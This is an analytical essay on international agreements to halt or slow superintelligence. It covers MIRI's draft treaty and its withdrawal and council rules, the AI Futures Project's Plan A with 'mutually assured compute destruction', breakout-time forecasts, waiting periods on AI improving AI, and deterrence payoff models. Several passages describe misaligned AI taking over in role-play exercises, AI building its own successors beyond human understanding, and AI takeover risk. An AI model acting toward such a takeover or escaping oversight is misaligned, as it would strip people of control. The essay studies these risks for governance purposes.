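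Finke's warning that countries without a way out are more likely to cheat applies here too. Article XV allows withdrawal, but if B has decided that superintelligence is worth building, a lawful exit gives it nothing it wants. It can instead stay and either comply or cheat while keeping its chips. Harsher exit terms therefore make the agreement depend more on catching and stopping cheats.

This objection is strongest in the case Finke considers, where some outsiders can still develop advanced AI. Finke recommends a withdrawal clause mainly because of those outsiders, and would leave it out if there were none. Scher and colleagues aim to ensure there are none, by drawing in every country that matters and denying chips to the rest. If they succeeded, governments would have one less reason to want a way out, but a government that changed its mind would still be a problem.

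Force may be enough to stop a weak state, but the United States and China have nuclear weapons, and a strike on either could start a nuclear war. The military precedents that Scher and colleagues cite include strikes on Iraq in 1998 and Iran in 2025, neither of which had nuclear weapons. Penalties don't always work even against weaker states. Scher and colleagues themselves note that North Korea left the Non-Proliferation Treaty, tested a nuclear weapon in 2006 and continued its programme despite UN sanctions. MIRI also describes how the agreement could unravel if a state makes a dash for superintelligence because it thinks it can finish before anyone stops it. Other states that aren't sure they can stop it may then use their own chips to join the race.

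### Do unlimited agreements last longer?

Finke and MIRI between them describe several arms control treaties, some with unlimited terms and some without:

| Treaty | Term | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty (1972) | Unlimited | The United States withdrew in 2002 |
| Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty (1987) | Unlimited | The United States withdrew in 2019, citing Russian violations |
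| Biological Weapons Convention (1972) | Unlimited | Nobody has withdrawn, but Russia has admitted a violation |
| Non-Proliferation Treaty (1968) | 25 years, then extended indefinitely in 1995 | North Korea withdrew in 2003 |
| Washington Naval Treaty (1922) | At least about 14 years | It ended after Japan gave notice |
| New START (2010) | 10 years, with a five-year extension | Russia suspended its participation before the treaty expired |

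The two unlimited treaties that broke down lasted about 30 years each, roughly twice as long as the Washington Naval Treaty and New START. This is weak evidence that an unlimited term helps, because there are few cases and governments may choose unlimited terms for promises they expect to keep easily. The Non-Proliferation Treaty began with a fixed term and has outlasted both of the unlimited treaties that broke down. No member has left the Biological Weapons Convention, but not all have complied with it.

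One clear advantage of an unlimited term is that the agreement continues if nobody does anything. The United States and Russia renewed New START only shortly before it would have lapsed. If either had refused, the limits would have ended without anyone withdrawing. To end an unlimited agreement, a government has to withdraw and take the blame. That didn't stop the United States from leaving the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty once it wanted to build defences against smaller enemies. But neither treaty required a departing state to disarm, so they can't show how long an agreement like MIRI's would last.

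Governments could also write an agreement with no right of withdrawal. Finke explains that under the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a state generally can't leave such an agreement without the consent of all the parties. One exception covers some fundamental changes that nobody foresaw, and Finke thinks it might apply if a country outside the agreement gained a realistic chance of building better AI than the signatories had.

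### Who decides that the danger is over

Under MIRI's draft, the decision belongs to an Executive Council, which at first consists of the United States and China but might later include other countries. The council acts by unanimous consent, according to MIRI's *Summary* of the draft. All members of the agreement attend a review conference every three years, but only the council can amend the text. A technical body can adjust the limits on training, subject to the council's veto. The halt could therefore end while the agreement remained in force, if the limits rose as safety research advanced.

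Neither the United States nor China can relax the rules alone under pressure from its companies, because both must consent to any change. But either can keep the limits in place after the danger has passed, perhaps because it expects to fall behind once development resumes.

*A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, an earlier version published to accompany the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, spread this power more widely. Its council had 15 members, including the five permanent members of the UN Security Council, and could change the training limits by majority vote. Changes to the main text needed every member state's acceptance. Scher and colleagues prefer a small council because it can respond faster, but it leaves other states without a vote. Two rival powers could tighten the rules on C, which couldn't leave without surrendering its chips.

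The council must also reach consensus before inspectors visit a suspicious site, so the United States and China could apparently each block an inspection on their own soil. Each would still run its own intelligence effort and could take protective action before the council reviewed it. Enforcement between the two powers that matter most would therefore depend largely on what each could discover about the other and what it dared to do alone.

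The halt could also end before anyone had made superintelligence safe. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that leaders might come to fear that a secret project would succeed despite the agreement. Those leaders would then have to weigh that risk against the risk of leaving the agreement and building superintelligence themselves.

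## The case for designing the agreement to fail safely

Plan A, the AI Futures Project's proposal to delay superintelligence by about ten years, starts from the fear that leaders will eventually abandon any halt. The project would like the agreement to last but gives it only about an even chance of surviving that long in good shape. It wants governments to do as much safety work as possible while they can, and it wants a collapse to leave nobody in a winning position.

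Under Plan A, the United States and China tell each other where their AI chips are and temporarily stop training new models. They then resume under joint limits, in data centres that both can inspect, and companies must publish their research methods. Development pauses again in the mid-2030s, when AI is about as capable as the best human experts. Companies run vast numbers of these systems as alignment researchers in heavily guarded data centres. Nobody builds superintelligence until around 2040, or later if the research hasn't succeeded. Scott Alexander, who wrote parts of the scenario, summarises it in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*. The authors give something like this a 5–20% chance of happening. Even if it does happen, Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the group, sees roughly a 15% chance of total catastrophe, according to *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*,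 an interview recorded in July 2026.

### Why not stop completely?

Alexander's main worry about going too slowly is that the agreement will collapse before anyone has made good use of it. The START and New START treaties together held for a few decades, while the Iran nuclear deal barely lasted two years. If governments stopped AI for fifty years and did nothing else, they would probably end up back where they began. These examples show that treaties end, but not that a decade or two is the limit, since the two START treaties together lasted about three times as long as Plan A's delay.

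Hidden chips also limit how long a halt can last. The group estimates that inspectors could account for 98.5% of existing chips. A government that secretly kept the rest would probably need more than a decade to reach an intelligence explosion, in which AI does the research and progress becomes very rapid. During a complete halt, that secret project would be the only one advancing. Kokotajlo argues that under Plan A, governments could let the open projects advance just fast enough to stay ahead of it. Training also gets cheaper as chips and methods improve, and once a university's computers are enough to train a dangerous AI, inspectors can no longer find everyone who might do it. Alexander adds that a long delay leaves people exposed to nuclear war, engineered pandemics and other dangers that good AI might reduce.

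Kokotajlo's group has run about ten role-playing exercises that begin with the two powers interested in a deal like Plan A. In roughly two of them, the players cut the computing power available for AI development but didn't open up the research, and they made little progress on alignment over several years. A new American administration then lifted the limits, development raced ahead, and misaligned AI took over. We can't tell how often this would happen from ten games among people who already worry about AI, but they illustrate how a pause can last for years without making anyone safer.

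In the discussion of the announcement, one author says a complete halt "might even be better than Plan A". Kokotajlo would lean towards a halt if he were convinced that governments could make stable agreements lasting decades. He also thinks people should choose a halt if they are very afraid that regulators will approve something dangerous, since Plan A requires regulators to make many decisions about what to approve.

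The choice also depends on how much capable AI would help with alignment. In *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz reports that Nate Soares of MIRI expects people who use AI to work on alignment to converge on wrong answers. If Soares is right, the extra capability that Plan A allows adds danger but little safety. Soares still sees some hope in the plan, because the attempt might produce evidence that persuades world leaders to stop completely.

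### Destroying the new chips

Plan A has a weakness that a complete halt on chipmaking would avoid. Companies keep building data centres throughout the agreement, which adds to the overhang and would make a collapse more dangerous the later it came. In Kokotajlo's illustration, countries that were a year away from superintelligence in 2029 might be only a month away in 2033.

The authors propose ensuring that the United States and China can each destroy the other's new data centres if the agreement breaks down. They call this *mutually assured compute destruction* ("compute" means computing power). Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) had already proposed a form of deterrence in which states sabotage any rival's bid for dominance through AI. Under Plan A, the rivals would agree in advance to make themselves vulnerable to sabotage.

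Kokotajlo recommends combining two ways to put new AI chips out of use if the agreement collapses. Manufacturers could design the chips to work only while they keep receiving codes from the rival country, so that either country could shut down the other's chips by withholding the codes. Each country could also build its new data centres within the rival's reach, with American ones in Mongolia and Chinese ones in Canada. If the agreement collapsed, Chinese troops could seize the sites in Mongolia, and the Americans inside would presumably wreck the chips first. If a data centre were outside Washington instead, China would have to fire missiles at American soil to destroy it, which could start a world war.

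Some politicians would distrust a switch inside a chip, and others would refuse to build in Mongolia. Canadian voters might not want to host Chinese data centres put there partly because American troops could easily reach them. Kokotajlo doesn't insist on Canada, and expects that some country would agree to host them in return for money and influence over AI.

Each side would also keep a reserve of chips, roughly equal to what it owned before the agreement, that its rival could not destroy. Whether the agreement collapsed in 2033 or 2039, both sides would go back to about the computing power they had in 2030. New chips would no longer shorten breakout time each year, so a late collapse would be little more dangerous than an early one. The length of the agreement is therefore supposed to matter less. If the agreement could end safely on any date, negotiators wouldn't have to predict when the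 danger window will close.

Destroying chips doesn't erase what people have learned, though. In Forethought's critique of the plan, Tom Davidson points out that by then China would have caught up with American algorithms, and probably with American chip technology. The balance of power would not return to what it was in 2030. The plan also depends on whether a government would really destroy the data centres.

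### Would the injured side carry out the threat?

Davidson doubts that the threat of losing its data centres would deter a country from breaking the agreement. Suppose the United States breaks it and starts racing. China can destroy the American data centres, but the United States will then destroy the Chinese ones. If China joins the race instead, both countries keep their data centres. The prospect of American retaliation therefore deters China from punishing the breach.

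This problem is smaller for nuclear deterrence, because a country that has suffered a full nuclear attack has little left to lose by hitting back. The table below compares the two cases with invented payoffs for an offender, A, and an injured party, B. A payoff of zero represents the situation before A acted. B's payoff is −100 for total ruin and −40 for losing its data centres. If B destroys A's data centres, the chance that A's race will ruin B falls to 10%.

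| What A has done | If B retaliates | If B holds back | Better for B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Launched a full nuclear attack | A −100, B −100 | A +10, B −100 | No difference |
| Resumed racing, with a 30% chance of ruining B | A −40, B −50 | A +20, B −30 | Hold back |
| Resumed racing, with a 70% chance of ruining B | A −40, B −50 | A +20, B −70 | Retaliate |

After a nuclear attack, retaliating leaves B no worse off, so A can't count on B's restraint. But when A's race has a 30% chance of ruining B, B is better off letting A race. If A knows this, it gains 20 by breaking the agreement. The threat deters A only when A expects B to be very frightened.

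More generally, let D be what retaliation costs B, and L what B loses if A's race ruins it. Let p be the chance of ruin if B holds back, and q the chance if B retaliates. B does better to retaliate only if

(p − q)L > D.

With the numbers in the table, p has to be above 50%. Davidson gives reasons to think that D would be large and that q might not be much lower than p.

Retaliation might do little for China because the United States would already have pulled ahead, and would still have its algorithms after losing its data centres. It could even make China's position worse. In the scenario, by 2040 the United States has 35% of the world's computing power and China has 20%, while the United States holds 80% of the chips in reserve and China holds 8%. If everything except the reserve were destroyed, China would have a tenth as much computing power as the United States, down from more than half.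 An American threat is therefore more believable than a Chinese one, because if China broke the agreement, the United States would improve its relative position by destroying both countries' new data centres.

Retaliation would have to reach far beyond the data centres. If the chip factories survived, the offender could quickly replace its lost chips, and if its robots survived, they could quickly build new factories. Plan A therefore puts factories and robots within the rival's reach too, and Davidson calculates that retaliation would destroy most of the physical economy. He notes that Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, successfully lobbied the American government to remove export controls on its chips. Businesses would resist the destruction of most of the economy much more strongly.

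Kokotajlo expects the cost to be significant at first and to rise as more of the economy depends on AI. In the example, if D rises from 40 to 60 and nothing else changes, a 70% chance of ruin is no longer enough to make retaliation worthwhile. A threat that B would carry out in 2031 might be a bluff by 2038. The length of the agreement would then matter after all, because the threat would weaken as the number of chips it has to cover grew. Fear of a race could rise too, since more chips would make a race faster and more dangerous. But Davidson warns that presidents change and public support for a slowdown may fade.

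### A price that is supposed to be high

Kokotajlo agrees that the cost would be huge, and says "that's good", because he doesn't want governments to destroy each other's data centres over a tariff, or over a risk that ordinary diplomacy could handle. He imagines a Chinese company working on AI that keeps learning after its release, which might make existing safety methods useless. If American officials were worried but not terrified, they could threaten tariffs or new controls. They would destroy the data centres only to prevent something even worse, such as a rival's imminent takeover of the world.

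In the table, this means that B should retaliate at 70% and hold back at 30%. That is a reasonable aim and answers the charge that the threat is always empty, but it also lets A safely break the agreement whenever B is only moderately afraid. Kokotajlo accepts this and describes a future American president who favours AI and takes office after real progress on alignment. Companies say they can now build superintelligence safely. Other governments aren't sure but don't want to wreck their economies over something that will probably be fine, so the United States "calls their bluff" and goes ahead.

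Kokotajlo still prefers this to the present race. Governments would have had years to study the danger, and they would be holding back because they judged it fairly small. But they could be wrong, and he says his greatest worry is that regulators will approve something dangerous. If they do, the race will run on all the computing power built during the agreement. How much this adds to the risk depends on how dangerous AI would have been otherwise. As Davidson says, if an intelligence explosion already had a 99% chance of killing everyone, a faster one could hardly add to the danger. If the risk would otherwise have been 10%, the extra speed could raise it a great deal.

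Governments would also find it hard to tell how serious a breach was. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, a critique of the AI Futures Project's plan, points out that radar can detect a missile launch, whereas experts might disagree about whether a dangerous AI project had begun. The critique objects that the plan has no procedure for settling such disputes before they reach the point of destruction, so the two presidents would have to bargain and threaten until one gave way. One of the plan's authors replied that the group would welcome a better procedure, and that even this arrangement would improve on the present situation.

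A government might also use the threat for purposes other than enforcing the agreement. If China's economy depended less on AI chips than America's did, China might gain by destroying both countries' chips, even if nobody had broken the agreement. According to *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, Vitalik Buterin, co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, sees an advantage in a threat that hits everyone, because a government can't use it to cut off its opponents while exempting itself. That safeguard is weaker when one side would suffer much less than the other.

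### Taking the decision away from people

If leaders might lose their nerve, they could automate the punishment. Davidson suggests programming highly reliable AI systems to bomb data centres when they detect a violation, with no human approval. A could then no longer count on B backing down. In the table's second row, B would still regret the retaliation, but A would expect to lose 40 and would have no reason to defect.

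Automatic bombing would take away governments' power to decide whether a violation was worth answering. They would have to define a violation in advance, and a dispute like the one over AI that keeps learning could end in destruction even if both presidents would rather have kept talking. They also couldn't stop bombing triggered by a false alarm, and that risk would grow with the length of the agreement. If the system had a 1% chance of a false alarm each year, it would have an almost 10% chance of at least one in ten years. Automatic bombing would also conflict with the understanding between Trump and Xi that Bessent described to Reuters after their November 2026 meeting, which calls for human involvement in such decisions.

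Another problem is that automatic retaliation would have to be ready during the 2030s, when the safety of Plan A still depends on keeping AI under guard because nobody fully trusts it. In Alexander's summary, governments give AI the final say over matters such as nuclear weapons only in about 2040, once they are very sure it is aligned.

Davidson leans towards a different design, in which governments start by banning new data centres and chip factories while letting AI improve slowly through better software. If that agreement collapsed, countries would have to spend time building data centres before they could race at full speed, and this delay wouldn't depend on anyone carrying out a threat. Governments could also change course more easily, since they could allow more chips later but would be very reluctant to destroy chips they already had.

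Kokotajlo calls this a "very reasonable alternative" but has reservations. Governments can't make people forget an algorithm the way they can destroy a data centre. He also expects new methods to break safety techniques more often than larger versions of existing systems would. Extra chips would let companies choose safer kinds of AI even if those needed ten times as much computing power.

A commenter on the AI Futures Project's announcement would go further and have governments destroy many of the existing chips and the factories and machines that make them. The commenter thinks rebuilding the industry and training advanced AI again would take 10 to 20 years, which would give governments time to revive a failed agreement. Every country would undergo something like the disarmament that MIRI's draft requires of a state that leaves. One of Plan A's authors replied that the idea was "plausibly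 as good or better" than Plan A, but worried that a secret project with 100,000 chips would have a much larger advantage if everyone else had given up theirs.

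## How quickly a defector could gain a decisive lead

The danger of a secret project with 100,000 chips depends on its breakout time, which estimates put anywhere from months to decades. This is the first point on which the cases for a fixed term, an unlimited ban and a safe collapse differ. If B could win within months, A might still be arguing about the evidence when B finished. A would then want B to own no large clusters of chips, as MIRI proposes for states that leave, or want the ability to destroy them, as in Plan A. If B needed ten years, inspectors would have plenty of time, and a short agreement that both sides could renew might be enough.

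### How AI research could speed itself up

The main reason to expect a short breakout is that AI is taking over the work of improving AI. Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, explained the idea to the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026) in *AI researchers debate what we should do next*. A company with a fixed stock of chips and a roughly fixed amount of data builds a better AI, which finds ways to get more out of the same chips and so helps to build an even better one. If this continues long enough, the company might get ten years of progress in six months. People call this a *software-only singularity* because it needs no new hardware.

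Progress doesn't have to accelerate, though. Better AI does research faster, but each discovery may also be harder to make than the one before. Suppose better methods double what a company can do with its chips, and the first doubling takes six months. Ten doublings would make the same chips about a thousand times as useful. With these invented figures, the time they take depends on whether each doubling is quicker or slower than the last:

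| Each doubling takes | Time for ten doublings |
|---|---|
| 20% less time than the one before | 2.2 years |
| The same time | 5 years |
| 20% more time than the one before | 13 years |

The tenth doubling takes about 24 days if the doublings get quicker, and more than two and a half years if they get slower. Much of the disagreement about takeoff speed is over which pattern is right and how many doublings are possible before researchers run out of improvements.

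### Fast and slow forecasts

Anthropic let METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, review internal data and interview staff. In findings published in November 2026, METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, and thought that help from AI explained much of the difference, according to ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026). The estimate is rough, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times the earlier rate, according to Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026). Mowshowitz also reports that METR observed no bottlenecks or strong diminishing returns that would prevent further acceleration, though one company's experience over one year can't show how long that will remain true.

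In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues at the AI Futures Project (2026) calculate from METR's figures that AI's help alone has made progress about 1.7 times as fast as it used to be. They used several methods to estimate when AI will fully automate AI research, by which they mean roughly the point at which a company would rather fire all its human researchers than give up its AI.

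| Method | Estimated date |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent improvement in AI's research judgement in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Extend the growth in how much staff say AI speeds up their work | Mid-2028 |
| Extend the growth in the share of research tasks that Anthropic has automated | Late 2027 |
| Run the group's full model, keeping only the cases that match METR's estimate | February 2027 |

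The first three methods leave out further acceleration from automation. After weighing all the evidence, the group's members think full automation will probably come in 2027 unless somebody deliberately slows development. They give a 35–65% chance that AI will be able to do all white-collar work before 2028.

Much of the evidence behind these methods comes from a single company over a short period, so their agreement counts for less than it would if the evidence were broader. The group's model also has a poor recent record. Less than three months earlier, even its most aggressive version gave less than a 4% chance that AI would speed up progress this much by November. The model underestimated the pace in August, and it could be overestimating it now.

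If a halt began today, a defector would be resuming the same work, so these forecasts are also rough estimates of breakout time. Lifland and colleagues report that a simple model by Tom Davidson gives superintelligence in about a year if a software-only singularity happens. Paul Christiano, who heads the Alignment Research Center, told Patel (2026, *Paul Christiano*) that without a slowdown there was a one-in-three chance that superintelligence powerful enough to overthrow the government would exist within a year.

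Erdil expects a much longer wait. In the discussion with Daniel Kokotajlo that Patel published, Erdil put the chance of a software-only singularity within three years at 10–20%, while Kokotajlo put it above 50%. Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040. Full automation is a broader milestone than automating AI research, so dates for the two are not directly comparable, but they suggest very different breakout times. Erdil doesn't think slow progress is certain, and both agree that even a 20% chance of an intelligence explosion calls for serious planning.

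Changing one assumption in the fast forecast can also produce a slower one. *AI Takeoff* (ronbodkin, 2026) adapts the AI Futures Project's model by dividing research judgement into two skills. The first is choosing small experiments whose results will hold up in a large training run. AI can practise this because the large run soon shows whether it was right. The second is telling whether a higher score reflects anything useful in the real world, which is much harder to check. If AI learns both skills at the same speed, AI that beats top experts at nearly everything arrives in June 2027. If it learns the second only a sixth as fast as the first, the date is 20 months later, in February 2029. Nobody can yet test the assumption about relative learning speed.

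In the opening example, A needed eight months to detect a defection and respond. If breakout takes a year, A has only four months to spare, so the two governments would need a commitment that lasts until inspection or defences improve. If breakout takes more than a decade, the danger window may not open for a long time, so the governments could start with a short commitment, as long as they renewed it before the window opened.

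A defector's breakout time also depends on when the halt begins. If the two governments stopped after AI had automated AI research, a defector would have only the last and fastest stage left to complete. That might take a few months, even if getting from the AI of 2026 to superintelligence would have taken several years.

### What a lead of a few months is worth

ABC News reports that Amodei thinks the leading American companies are usually within a few months of one another, and that their lead over Chinese models seldom exceeds six to twelve months. Finke's figure of about seven months falls within that range. Both are rough estimates, and Amodei was arguing that a six-week delay is a serious sacrifice, which a small lead would make more convincing.

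A seven-month lead is worth more when AI is improving quickly. If progress runs at m times its ordinary pace, a lead of L months is worth mL months of ordinary progress. The table also gives the value of the eight months a defector would have before A's response took effect.

| Pace of progress | Value of a seven-month lead | Value of an eight-month head start |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 7 months | 8 months |
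| Twice as fast | 1.2 years | 1.3 years |
| Five times as fast | 2.9 years | 3.3 years |
| Ten times as fast | 5.8 years | 6.7 years |

If AI progressed at ten times the ordinary pace, a seven-month lead would be about as large as the gap between the language models of early 2021 and those of late 2026. A government with today's models could probably do a great deal of harm to a rival that had only the earlier ones.

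The lead in calendar time doesn't grow, however. If China speeds up when it reaches the same stage, it still reaches each later stage seven months after the United States. The United States would have seven months in which its AI was far better, and would have to use them to stop China from catching up. If it didn't try, or failed, its advantage would shrink once its own progress slowed. A decisive advantage therefore requires both a fast takeoff and a government willing to act against its rival.

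In a Forethought report, *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, Parrack (2026) argues that the American lead in research matters less than the lead in computing power, which is about nine to one. One leading American company may have about 3.5 times the computing power of its Chinese counterpart, which Parrack estimates could make its research about 1.9 times as fast at the same level of AI. The extra chips can also run more copies of the finished AI. If China put half its computing power into research and the United States matched that amount, the United States would have 17 times as much as China left for everything else, so parity in research would not give the two countries equal power.

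Parrack's figures also suggest how quickly a small secret project could move. In them, 3.5 times as much computing power makes research 1.9 times as fast, so speed rises roughly with the square root of computing power. If this held over a much wider range, a project with a hundredth of a leading company's chips would work about a tenth as fast, and would need ten years for a breakout that would take the company one. The AI Futures Project similarly estimates that breakout would take more than a decade for a government that hid 1.5% of its chips. Inspectors who found most of the chips could therefore greatly delay breakout, even in a fast takeoff.

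Theft could undo this, because a secret project that began with stolen weights (the files of numbers that make up a trained model) would skip most of the research. It would still need enough chips to run the model, but its breakout time would depend much more on the victim's security than on its own scientists. Parrack warns that China could take much or all of the American lead overnight by copying American models or stealing their weights. Christiano fears that China could steal a superintelligence in the middle of an intelligence explosion, and that American companies then could not risk slowing down even if they saw their own models going wrong.

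### Why a lead might not be decisive

Sceptics doubt that AI can speed up its own development for long without more hardware, a scenario called a software-only singularity. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) measures progress by the length of the tasks that AI can complete. Longer tasks need more computing power and better algorithms, and finding better algorithms requires experiments, which also use computing power. In the paper's model, if computing power grows half as fast, so does task length. The model can't count as evidence against a software-only singularity, because it rules one out by assuming that researchers can't improve algorithms without more experiments.

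If computing power sets the pace, a defector has to assemble a large and growing stock of chips, which takes years and is hard to hide. The commitment would then have to last as long as a rival could gain a decisive lead by building data centres, but its early years would be fairly safe. A five-year agreement with good inspection might be a reasonable start. But in a software-only singularity, the chips a country already owned at signing could be enough to win.

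*The AI Race Isn't Real* (Arbel and Tokson, 2026) emphasises how quickly knowledge spreads. OpenAI released o1, its first model trained to reason at length before answering, in September 2024. OpenAI revealed little about how the model worked, but rivals now knew the approach could succeed, and the Chinese company DeepSeek released a comparable model four months later. Rivals also learn by training on a leading model's answers. Anthropic has described campaigns by three Chinese companies that used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with its models.

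Arbel and Tokson acknowledge that some leads have lasted for decades, such as in stealth aircraft and the machines that make advanced chips. Those leads depend on factories and practical skills that are hard to copy, whereas AI methods spread through papers, public access to models and staff who change jobs. But in a fast takeoff, a rival that takes four months to copy a breakthrough may be too late. If progress were ten times faster than usual, the rival would by then be more than three years of ordinary progress behind.

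When AI advances spread quickly, a defector has less time to exploit its lead, so a shorter commitment could be enough. But a breakthrough that B makes in secret might also soon reach C, D and several companies. A commitment between two governments would then be less likely to contain the danger, even though neither government would be as likely to dominate the other.

Nuclear weapons give another reason for doubt. To dominate a nuclear power, a state would have to reduce the expected damage from retaliation to a level it would accept. Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, think it is not at all clear that powerful AI would make this possible, because many demanding technical conditions would have to hold at once. Arbel and Tokson point out that many Chinese nuclear systems are not connected to networks that an AI could attack.

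If nuclear deterrence survives, a country that loses the race is worse off but keeps its independence, so ordinary penalties might be enough to deter defection. But governments may doubt that deterrence will survive. Patell and Guest warn that a state that feared for its existence might attack a rival to stop it from building powerful AI, even at some risk of nuclear war. A commitment made to prevent such an attack has to last as long as the fear does. If the state expected to catch up later, it would need reassurance only until then, which supports a limited term.

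Like Prasad and Welch, Arbel and Tokson reject the idea that the race has a finish line. They argue that a country could win for good only by conquering its rival, destroying the rival's ability to do AI research, or threatening it into permanent submission. They also expect self-improvement to run into diminishing returns and shortages of hardware and electricity, which would let competitors catch up. If they are right, governments would do better with permanent rules that they revise from time to time, or with a series of shorter agreements.

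They make a partial exception for superintelligence, which they think could give a country enormous strategic advantages. They oppose racing to build it mainly because nobody knows how to control it. MIRI's reason for an unlimited commitment is similar.

### What a delay of weeks achieves

Most of the measures that companies have adopted or proposed last for weeks. In November 2026, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) called for a speed limit on AI that improves AI. Under the proposed law, a company that trained a significantly more capable model would have to wait before using it to improve future models. The wait would be 60 to 90 days at first, and a government agency could lengthen it substantially. The aim is to prevent AIs from building their own successors, one after another, without anyone understanding what is happening. Amodei doesn't think today's AI can do this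 but expects it may be able to soon.

Anthropic adopted a much shorter wait of 14 days. BNN Bloomberg's *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) attributes the difference to the pressure on AI companies to keep up with one another and satisfy investors. Constantin's *Anthropic's next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (2026) reports that the rule applies to any model that advances the frontier, and that Amodei calls it an experiment and says the wait may grow longer. Anthropic also postponed training its next generation of models by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve security and alignment. Amodei called that delay "very substantial" because leading American companies are so close together.

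A waiting period slows research by making companies use older AI to do it, and this effect grows as progress speeds up. At twice the ordinary pace of progress, a 60-day wait leaves the AI doing the research about four months of ordinary progress behind the best model. At ten times the ordinary pace, the gap is about 20 months.

A simple model makes this more exact. Let I(t) be AI's research ability on date t, and suppose that ability grows at a rate proportional to the ability of the AI doing the research. With a waiting period of w, that AI dates from t − w, so

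dI/dt = g I(t − w).

If ability grows exponentially at a rate λ, then

λ = g e^(−λw).

Without a wait, λ equals g. A longer wait reduces λ, and the reduction is larger when g is high:

| Time for AI's research ability to double without a wait | With a 14-day wait | With a 60-day wait |
|---|---|---|
| 12 months | 12.3 months | 13.3 months |
| 3 months | 3.3 months | 4.2 months |
| 1 month | 1.3 months | 2 months |

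A 60-day wait barely slows progress when ability doubles once a year, but halves its speed when ability doubles every month. This model leaves out human researchers, who don't have to wait, and any growth in computing power.

Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, estimates the effects with the AI Futures Project's much fuller model. These are the median delays:

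| Waiting period | Delay to full automation of AI research | Delay to automation of nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| 14 days | 2 weeks | 4 weeks |
| 60–90 days | About 2 months | 3.5–5 months |

The wait delays the second milestone more because it keeps slowing research after AI has taken over the work. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, find that a 14-day wait would delay superintelligence by 37 days. They also use the AI Futures Project's model, so their results don't independently confirm Lifland's. The delays are modest because research continues with the last AI model to complete its wait, which is only slightly worse than the newest one. The predicted takeoff is also short, so a wait that halves the speed of a two-month stage adds only two months.

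The 60–90-day estimate assumes that the wait begins in January 2027 and covers every small improvement, and Lifland calls these assumptions generous. Amodei's proposal covers only models with "significantly greater capabilities", so a company might put many small improvements to work without waiting. The 14-day estimate assumes that the rule stays in force throughout the takeoff, but Anthropic has adopted it as an experiment. All the estimates are medians of wide distributions, and they would change if the model's takeoff speed were wrong.

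The six-week training delay has even less effect in Lifland's model, postponing dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, though Lifland thinks this is a slight underestimate. During the delay, Anthropic's researchers can keep finding better methods with the models they already have, then use those methods when training begins in January. The delay could still help if Anthropic used the time to protect the new model from theft, since a stolen model could shorten another country's breakout by far more than a few days.

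Longer waits would do more. In *How to pace the US frontier*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (August 2026) suggested that companies should do AI research only with models that had finished training at least nine months earlier. Governments could also limit the computing power that companies use for research. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Larsen and Dean (2026) propose a 15% cap on the share of computing power that goes to making AI more capable. They roughly estimate that a cap starting in January 2027 would delay the intelligence explosion by a year, though they think even that is probably not enough to prevent an AI takeover. In *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags*, elifland and romeo (2026) would ideally combine a cap with a wait, because a cap slows research immediately while a wait has more of its effect later.

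The American lead limits how long the United States can delay alone. A delay of two to four weeks uses up little of a lead of six to twelve months, but five months might use up most of it and a year might use up all of it. The United States could lose less of its lead than this, because Chinese companies would have weaker American models to copy or steal. Lifland thinks making the risk very small will take many years of slowdown, far longer than the American lead, and so will probably require an agreement with China.

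A waiting period restrains only companies that obey it, and a company could break it in secret. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, his first essay on the subject, Amodei hoped that slowing down might gain an extra year or two. Gould and Bostock conclude that his current proposals would not achieve this even if companies complied. *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing* (annawang, 2026) proposes that a company send an auditor a digital fingerprint of each new model, then use the model only for safety testing until the wait ends. The company could keep training the model during the wait, so if it defected, it could put the improved model to work that day. After a 60-day wait at ten times the ordinary pace of progress, that model would be 20 months of ordinary progress ahead of the one the company had been allowed to use.

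## Whether punishment can work when the gains from defecting come first

A company that secretly broke a waiting period could still suffer for it later. Regulators might fine it, and rivals might stop waiting too. Many agreements rely on the threat of such losses. Neither side can physically stop the other from cheating, but they expect to deal with each other for years, and each would rather keep the agreement than make one quick gain.

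### Later losses against a quick gain

Suppose B gains G once if it defects. A then withdraws its cooperation for good, and B loses H in every later period. B cares less about the future than about the present. Let d be the weight it gives to the next period, so that it counts a loss of 1 as d if the loss comes next period, d² if it comes the period after, and so on. The later losses add up to H(d + d² + d³ + …), which equals Hd/(1 − d). B keeps the agreement if

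G ≤ Hd/(1 − d).

If H is 1 and d is 0.9, B's later losses have a present value of 9. Defecting for a gain of 5 would therefore leave B worse off, even though 5 is far more than B would lose in any single period.

This assumes that A can still punish B afterwards. Suppose instead that B has a probability p of gaining a decisive advantage, which is worth an extra D and leaves nobody able to punish it. B now suffers the later losses only if it fails to win, so it keeps the agreement if

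(1 − p)Hd/(1 − d) ≥ G + pD.

With G = 5 and D = 20, the condition becomes 9(1 − p) ≥ 5 + 20p, and restraint fails once p exceeds about 14%. The cutoff is low because a better chance of winning raises the expected prize and also makes punishment less likely.

A could threaten something worse. With the other figures unchanged, these are the losses it would take to deter B:

| Chance that defection is decisive | Loss per period needed to deter B |
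|---|---|
| 0% | 0.6 |
| 14% | 1.0 |
| 50% | 3.3 |
| 90% | 25.6 |
| 100% | No loss is large enough |

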